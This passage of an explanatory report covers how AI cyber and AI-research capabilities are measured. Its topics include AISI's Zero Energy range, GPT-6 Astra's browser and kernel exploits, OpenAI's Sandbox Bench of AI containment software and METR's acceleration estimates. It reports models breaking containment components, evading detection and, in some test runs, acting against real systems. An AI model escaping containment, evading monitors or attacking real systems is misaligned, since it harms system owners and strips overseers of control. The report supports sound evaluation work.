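To test this, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range has a separate network for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and protective software on its machines. AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. It gave the models one goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems.

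AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three models ran with their hacking safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run. Because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, the dollar figures are also roughly what a successful break-in cost.

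AISI listed several reasons for caution. The protective software was automatic, and no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

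Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

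Astra may have improved least at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports results by skill. Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, but in only 52% of attempts at evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. On longer scenarios with several stages, its average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Tests on a simulated network with no defenders would show the improvement in network attacks but reveal little about the lack of improvement in evasion.

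### Expert-led tests on hardened software

OpenAI also had its own experts supervise Astra's long attempts to hack widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra received a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 subagents (additional AI workers). The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. An attempt succeeded if it produced a working exploit.

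Astra built its first browser exploit in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the target lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra was asked to adapt its exploit to that release and did so in another 12 hours. The finished exploit gave it control outside the browser's sandbox. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. Both exploits used previously unknown flaws.

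These tests come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. Partly because of these tests, it went on to label Astra Critical in September.

The main weakness of these results is that there are so few. OpenAI describes successes against two targets but gives no success rate, so we know that Astra can succeed but not how often it would. Astra also had source code, which attackers often lack for commercial products. OpenAI doesn't compare Astra with people who had the same targets and tools, so we don't know whether expert teams would have needed a week or several months.

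### Tests on real products

Irregular's FrontierCyber covers many more real targets, with 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each challenge has a specific goal but no planted flaws. Solving one may require finding a new flaw or using a known one that still works in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. The flaws Astra found affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, and Irregular is reporting them to the companies responsible.

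Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so expected difficulty was a poor predictor of how well these models did below the Elite level. This is also a reason to be careful with time horizons, which treat tasks that take people longer as harder for models. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

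There were only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time. This result therefore makes a high success rate unlikely but does not rule out occasional successes.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's expert-led results. But both could be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents for long attempts on a few targets, while Irregular ran a broad set of challenges without public internet access. The two may also have different standards for "hardened". In one of Irregular's browser challenges, for example, Astra's exploit worked with the browser's sandbox turned off, so Astra would have needed another flaw to compromise an ordinary installation.

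OpenAI built another test, Sandbox Bench, around software similar to what it uses to contain its own models. All but one of its 22 targets involve zero-days. Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on these components alone, because it adds further layers of security around them. Still, the test shows the risk that a skilled model could escape its test environment much more clearly than a general hacking score would.

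### Why test scores can understate ability

Most of these scores depend on how much effort the tester put into elicitation. In AISI's ranges, models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

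The largest gap in measurement is probably what people can do with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials that would measure this, in which some people attempt hacking tasks with a model's help and others with ordinary resources such as a search engine. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and OpenAI's experts deliberately withheld their help.

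Efforts to make testing safer can also make it less realistic. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because attackers have it. After agents in a few runs acted against real systems, AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened that access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). A model that benefits from looking things up could now do worse in a test than it would for a criminal.

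Testers also struggle to build hard tests fast enough. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would roughly double while AISI was building such a range. A new test therefore has to be much too hard for current models when work on it begins.

### Comparisons with human hackers

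The most direct human comparison in these tests comes from the experts AISI timed. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, about 70 times faster than the roughly 12 hours AISI thought an expert might need. This result and the near-perfect scores on AISI's longest challenges are good evidence that the best models match competent experts on many self-contained tasks of up to 12 hours.

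It is much weaker evidence about the best hackers. AISI timed only a few people on its six longest challenges, and it notes that other experts could be faster or slower. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate for the whole attack. Neither the timings nor the estimate shows what an elite team could do with months to prepare.

A high placing in a hacking competition or bug-bounty ranking can be a misleading measure of how a model compares with top hackers. A competition that lasts a day or two favours a model that works quickly and can run as many copies at once. The organisers also have to choose tasks that people can finish in that time, so winning is weak evidence of ability on projects that take months.

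Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A ranking that adds up points for accepted reports rewards volume. Suppose a minor flaw earns 5 points and a severe one earns 50. A model that reports 400 minor flaws gets 2,000 points and ranks above a specialist who reports 30 severe ones and gets 1,500, even though the model hasn't shown that it can find a severe flaw. A fair comparison would also have to account for the work of any people who chose the model's targets or removed its false reports before submission.

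A convincing test of whether models match elite human teams would give both the same hardened targets, with active defenders, for several months. It would report every success and failure, and what each side spent. Astra's browser exploit took an impressive 41 hours in total, but no human team worked on the same browser, so we can't tell whether Astra matched the best teams.

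## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

A tester can measure hacking ability fairly directly by giving a model a target and seeing whether it gets in. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research is harder, because the developer has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help. Companies tend to publish figures that are easier to collect, such as the share of code that AI writes. Even when accurate, these figures can mislead readers about how much faster AI is improving.

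### Four quantities that people confuse

Arguments about AI research often treat four different quantities as if they were the same.

| Quantity | What it describes | Common measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill on research tasks | What a model can do in a test | Benchmarks, time horizons | Test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Share of work done by AI | How much staff hand over | Code written by AI, projects AI "leads" | Staff hand over the easiest work first |
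| Researcher productivity | How much more staff get done | Surveys, randomised trials | People misjudge their own speed |
| Speed of capability progress | How fast new models improve | Growth of a benchmark index | AI is only one possible cause |

Suppose a model passes 90% of a company's coding tests, and researchers let it write 80% of their code. Coding used to fill 40% of their week and now takes a fifth as long, while the other 60% (meetings, reading, waiting for results) hasn't changed. By the speed-up formula given earlier, their productivity rises by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.47.

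Suppose also that half of the company's progress used to come from researchers' work on algorithms and half from growing computing power. Overall progress is then 0.5 × 1.47 + 0.5, or about 1.24 times as fast as before. The company could truthfully report 90%, 80%, 47% or 24% for the same model in the same month.

A small gain in a model's accuracy on single steps can also produce a large gain in how often it completes whole jobs. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. Staff might give the 90% model only small pieces of work and hand whole jobs to the 99% model, although the two models' scores on single steps look similar.

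### What companies could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) proposes that companies track many metrics together, because no single number covers all four quantities. It divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, so they reveal little about whether AI can choose good ideas. One early experiment tested this skill by having AI systems predict which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts.

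Companies would track AI's skill with research tests and randomised trials that compare people with AI. They would measure how much work AI does in practice by recording how researchers spend their time, which important decisions involve AI, and what AI systems have permission to do. They would also survey staff about productivity and separate the results for safety teams and capability teams. If AI made capability researchers twice as productive and safety researchers only slightly more so, a company-wide average would hide the difference.

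Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking the number of researchers, how computing power is divided between uses, and the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on things like computing power rather than staff. If a company spends $600 million on computing power and $400 million on researchers, the capital share is 60%. It should rise if AI agents replace staff, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it is informative only alongside other measures.

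Several of the metrics concern oversight. Companies would count incidents in which AI systems subverted human control, and check past work for errors that reviewers had missed. Chan and colleagues want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. A rise in the use of AI for important decisions would be much more worrying if defects in the AI's work were rising too.

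Some of this data would be easy to collect, because companies already know how many researchers they employ and what they spend. Reviewing past work for missed errors would take the most effort, but it is probably among the most useful metrics for safety, because faster research is more dangerous if nobody catches the mistakes.

### Skill on research tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it tasks of known length and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

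chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time skilled people need for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's 50% horizon (h) was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.58. By this formula, Opus 4.5 would complete about a third of 16-hour tasks.

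A single time horizon gives an incomplete picture of how much a model helps researchers. Opus 4.5 set a record for the time horizon at a 50% success rate, but its horizon at 80% was about the same as that of older models. Such a model might help a lot when a researcher can quickly check the result and try again, but be little better than older models when the work has to be right the first time.

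METR revised its tests in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. It had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and its new estimate of the doubling time was much shorter. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power.

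Time horizons can't settle whether that has happened. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone who wants a longer figure has to extrapolate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on a benchmark index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, starting from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6:

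12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

That would be more than two working weeks, but the calculation assumes that the old relationship between index points and task length still holds beyond the longest tasks METR can measure. Anthropic has reported some direct evidence of skill on long tasks. Mythos Preview completed two of three AI R&D tasks that would take a person over 40 hours, though three tasks are far too few to estimate a success rate.

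Tests with clear scores also leave out much of what makes research difficult. For a more realistic test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

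Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. The judges may also have been hard to please because they were comparing the results with their own finished work. Still, the failures fit the debugging results described earlier, in which models did well when they could use a score to check whether they were improving and badly when they had to work out what was wrong. An agent that does all the engineering for a project could save a researcher weeks of work without being able to replace them.

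### The share of work done by AI

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is good evidence that engineers work differently now. It is much weaker evidence of how much research AI does, because code is only part of the work and some lines matter far more than others. If an engineer spends a day deciding on a five-line change to a training run, then has Claude write 500 lines of routine software in a few minutes, Claude has written about 99% of the lines.

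In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure research more directly and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, which it noted as a caveat because a model might overstate other models' contributions.

Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated this trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. This extrapolation may be too simple, because companies will probably automate the easiest research first, so the last quarter of the research could take much longer than the first. The effect on progress also depends on whether the 26% refers to projects, hours or importance. If AI led a quarter of projects but these were mostly minor, the effect would be small.

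OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

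The intervention figure is probably more informative than the label. An agent that needs one quick answer from a researcher during an eight-hour task has saved most of a day, but it may have saved very little if the researcher has to read through hours of work to find out why it is stuck. OpenAI's claim is mainly about skill, and showing how much labour the intern replaces would require records of researchers' time.

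### Why self-reports are unreliable

The best-known evidence on how well people judge AI's effect on their own speed is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software they already knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

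AI tools have improved a lot since early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold. Developers' overestimate of their own speed is the more lasting result. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.8), but they were working 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Repeating the trial has become harder because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate how useful AI is.

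Anthropic's surveys cover newer models but have no comparison group. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research. METR had also criticised a survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. It noted that Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a negative one.

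People can also overstate their productivity even when they correctly judge how long their work took. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* describes an August 2025 study of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, in which 27% of the work done with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done. A researcher might, for example, spend one hour with Claude making 20 extra charts that would take ten hours by hand. She could reasonably report a tenfold gain on that task, but without Claude she would have skipped the charts and saved an hour.

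Counting output doesn't rely on memory, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents arrived, which the company says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies.

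His analysis considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. By the speed-up formula, even instantaneous coding would then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. In general:

largest possible increase in code = 1 / (share of time not spent coding)

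An eightfold increase would be possible only if researchers had spent at least 87.5% of their time coding. If they spent less, some assumption must be wrong. AI may also have sped up their other work, or they may now write more code for each project, some of it not very useful. The amount of code alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

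The largest self-reported gain comes from informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, in which staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

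If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, their true gain would be about eightfold. There is no strong reason to expect the same error in both groups, but the calculation suggests that a bias of that size would explain only part of the difference between 12-fold productivity and twofold progress. Much of the rest probably comes from low-value extra work, waiting for experiments, and contributions to progress that don't depend on staff.

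The polls may be more useful for tracking change over time. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half the gain. If they exaggerated equally both times, the newer model did double their productivity. But Anthropic would need to ask the same people the same careful questions to be confident of that.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October.

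Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models with METR, along with records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw past estimates of algorithmic efficiency and forecasts for a future model. It held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides agreed on the topics in advance and left out particularly sensitive matters. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

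Before looking at this evidence, METR had reasons to doubt that progress would accelerate much. Good ideas get harder to find, and past progress depended heavily on growing computing power, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team disagreed internally and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

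The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. A model can improve rapidly at these but more slowly at messy work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

### How METR estimated the change in speed

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both versions combine benchmark results with item response theory, a method originally developed for human exams. Its basic formula is:

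chance that a model solves a question = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so a model doesn't have to take every test. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, says that Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from Anthropic's version aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

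To look for acceleration, Anthropic has fitted two connected straight lines to the index over time, one before a chosen date and one after it. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the acceleration. METR estimates that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's description of this result, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

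The interval accounts for random variation in the data but not for every choice an analyst could make. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures reports that Anthropic's earlier slope ratios for Mythos Preview also varied widely, from 1.86 to 4.28.

An uneven scale could also distort the ratio of the two slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale of its comparable indices by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The two slopes cover different parts of the scale, and a point at the top may not represent the same real improvement as a point lower down. Stretching the whole scale evenly wouldn't change the ratio, because both slopes would change by the same factor.

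Saturated benchmarks make this worse, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When a = 1, a model that goes from solving 50% of equally hard questions to 51% gains only 0.04 units of estimated ability. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 units, about 18 times as much. A few flawed questions could therefore greatly change the strongest models' scores.

### How unreleased models affect the estimate

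People outside Anthropic see its models only after release, so they may miss a recent change in speed. In spring 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. External estimates at the time put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's public index.

METR was able to include three newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and data from the newer models raised this to 1.9. Zvi argues that the internal models make it hard to maintain that there was a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in speed, though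 someone looking only at public models could still see it that way.

New models have a large effect on the ratio because the later line covers only about a year. In the example where the index used to rise by 10 points a year, ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 differ by two points over that year, which would hardly change the slope of a ten-year line. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is also well within METR's interval, so it is weak evidence that progress sped up further during the autumn.

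Analysts who add internal models also have to date all the models the same way. Suppose a company releases each model three months after training it. If an analyst dates older models by release and the newest by the end of training, a year of progress appears to take nine months, and the recent slope looks a third steeper than it is.

METR gets a much lower figure, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The first is that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. This possibility is a good reason not to treat 1.9 as precise. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the combined data could be more misleading and 1.9 would still be roughly right.

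### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, even though companies have traditionally improved models by training them with more computing power. The remaining possible explanations include AI assistance, larger research teams, better data and a run of unusually good ideas.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution then grew. According to METR, interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but the self-reports among them have all the problems described above.

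The 80% figure is easy to misread because it is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of the total speed. If progress used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, the speed would be 1.9 − 0.72, or 1.18. By this calculation, AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is less than the total change of 1.9 times. The difference matters for Anthropic's threshold because the policy compares progress both with earlier rates and with what the company would expect without significant help from AI.

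AI has contributed mostly by helping people, although researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon make major contributions on its own. Anthropic claims that Claude leads 26% of research work, which is compatible with AI mostly helping people if people supervise that work and much of it is relatively unimportant.

METR lists reasons why its overall estimate could be too high. Factors other than AI may have helped more than it thinks, the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline could substantially inflate the estimate. If a more typical rate in the earlier example was 12 points a year, a recent rate of 19 would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

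The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had recently increased further, automation of more research tasks could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. METR isn't confident in its finding that no major bottleneck was in sight for the next year, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

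The evidence for some acceleration on well-specified tasks is fairly good, because METR saw the scores of unreleased models and could rule out the most obvious alternative explanation. The evidence that the factor is close to 2 is weaker, and the evidence for AI's share is weaker still.

### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and describe in general terms what had been redacted. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

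The answer might not be clear even from the complete evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the same data.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures make the study more credible, but METR still depends on the companies it examines.

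Before METR reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety work. Chan and colleagues consider this division relatively easy to track. Without the check, the study can't show whether Anthropic is using faster research to improve safety at the same rate as capability.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a defence that ETV Bharat published in full, he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable because publishing a method for accelerating AI research could increase the danger the study was meant to assess.

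But this is mainly an argument against publication, and a government could examine the evidence without releasing it. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly with results combined across the industry. Zvi goes further and suggests the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

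## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Turning test results into a rating takes judgement because the thresholds use words like "many" and "plausibly". Even with a numerical estimate, such as METR's that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold, someone has to decide whether the evidence satisfies the wording. So far, developers have made that decision about their own models.

### Who makes the decision

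OpenAI's testers begin with automated evaluations. They decide in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model reaches that level, experts can investigate more closely, as they did when they supervised Astra's attempts to hack a browser and an operating system. The findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. Under the Preparedness Framework, a committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

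The Advisory Group therefore has influence but no veto. Outside testers can supply evidence, but they have no vote.

From October 2024 until its rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's policy left the final determination to the company's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer". According to ETV Bharat, that officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's study. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request external review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers do not give the trust control over the rating itself.

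### Warning margins

A developer that tests its models every few months may find that a new one is already well past a threshold. Google DeepMind tries to prevent this by setting alert thresholds below the critical level.

The gap needed between the alert level and the critical level depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in six months. If the critical level were a 40-hour task, a developer that tested every six months would need an alert at about 16.5 hours, or lower if it also wanted time to prepare safeguards. Even then, a model that jumped ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did, could pass both levels between two tests.

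Anthropic's experience suggests that such margins are hard to set. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give a warning before models reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on past observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving smoothly, but thought it might need proper predictions later.

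In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. That probably made each evaluation better. But if ability doubles every 4.7 months, the longer interval raises the required margin from about 1.6 times to about 2.4 times.

### Proof of crossing and failure to rule it out

If the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer that waits for proof will treat the model as below the threshold, while one that acts whenever it can't rule out a crossing will treat it as above.

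Which standard makes sense depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, M the cost of missing a real crossing, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better on average if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 10%. Waiting for 95% confidence would make sense only if a false alarm were 19 times as harmful as a missed crossing. That is hard to believe when a false alarm delays a product and a missed crossing could lead to an attack on critical systems. These estimates of harm are guesses, however, and people would be less likely to listen to a developer that raised the alarm over every model.

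Anthropic's policy explicitly used the "cannot rule out" standard until February 2026. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to have reached a threshold, or else act as though it had. OpenAI has often acted on similar reasoning. In February 2026, it said it was treating a model as High for hacking, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had been shown to be High.

The standard works well only if the developer tests its models rigorously. A developer that fails to draw out a model's full capabilities may get low scores and wrongly conclude that it has ruled out a crossing. If the tests are too easy for its models, the developer can't use them to rule out a crossing at all.

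### Astra

OpenAI applied both standards to Astra within a month. On the night of 6 August, based on that month's evaluations and expert assessments, it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day, while testing continued, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet tighter security controls. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold.

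A model meets the Critical definition if it satisfies either of two conditions, one on zero-day exploits and one on whole attacks. OpenAI's summary of its decision follows the wording about exploits. It describes a model that can turn unknown flaws into exploits for "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. The table compares both conditions with the published evidence, including some that appeared after the declaration.

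| Wording of the threshold | Published evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploits:** "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system, plus two zero-days used in a benchmark | Strong |
| "of all severity levels" | Serious flaws, with little about minor ones | Strong, if the phrase means "up to the most serious" |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | One browser and one operating system in the expert-led tests; 10 of 22 targets in a test of containment software | Weak to moderate |
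| "without human intervention" | Experts supervised but offered no ideas | Fairly strong |
| **Attacks:** "end-to-end novel strategies" | Mostly exploits in September; later, full takeover of AISI's simulated network | Moderate, since nobody has shown that the strategies were novel |
| "hardened targets" | AISI's network had protective software but no live defenders | Moderate |
| "only a high level desired goal" | AISI gave Astra one goal and planted no route to it | Strong |

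The word "many" is the hardest to interpret. Two products are not many, but an exploit for a popular browser could work on a huge number of machines. If "systems" means individual machines, one such exploit might be enough. If it means different kinds of software, OpenAI needs evidence from more targets than it has described in detail. Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets in Irregular's wider tests, which counts against the broader claim, although it had fewer resources there.

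"Without human intervention" is also ambiguous. When OpenAI's experts had Astra adapt its browser exploit to the official release, they corrected a fault in the test but did not help with the hacking. On a very strict reading, choosing the target and setting the new task could still count as human intervention.

OpenAI had less evidence about whole attacks when it made its decision. Breaking out of a browser or gaining full control of one computer is an important part of an attack, but an attacker also has to choose a route through an organisation and reach a goal. AISI's later test on its Zero Energy network covers much more of a whole attack. The test would be stronger evidence for the attack condition if people had been defending the network.

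The published evidence easily meets the "cannot rule out" standard. It also suggests that Astra probably meets the exploit condition, though one could reasonably object that two expert-led successes don't establish "many". OpenAI may have had stronger evidence that it didn't publish, since it described some of its results only as examples. A Critical rating makes Astra look impressive, which gave OpenAI a reason to exaggerate, but the rating also required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to build them.

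### Anthropic's answers during 2026

Anthropic took much longer to reach a firm answer about AI research. In February 2026, its threshold still concerned automating entry-level research work, and the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. If the model had, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them.

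Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it published a sabotage risk report for the model the same day. It had promised a few months earlier to write one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it no longer trusted its assessments enough to rely on them alone. Anthropic therefore did much of what a crossing would have required. This was sensible, since an error in the rating would then do less harm.

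Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one about the pace of progress and published its first Risk Report. METR reviewed the section on automated research and didn't think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

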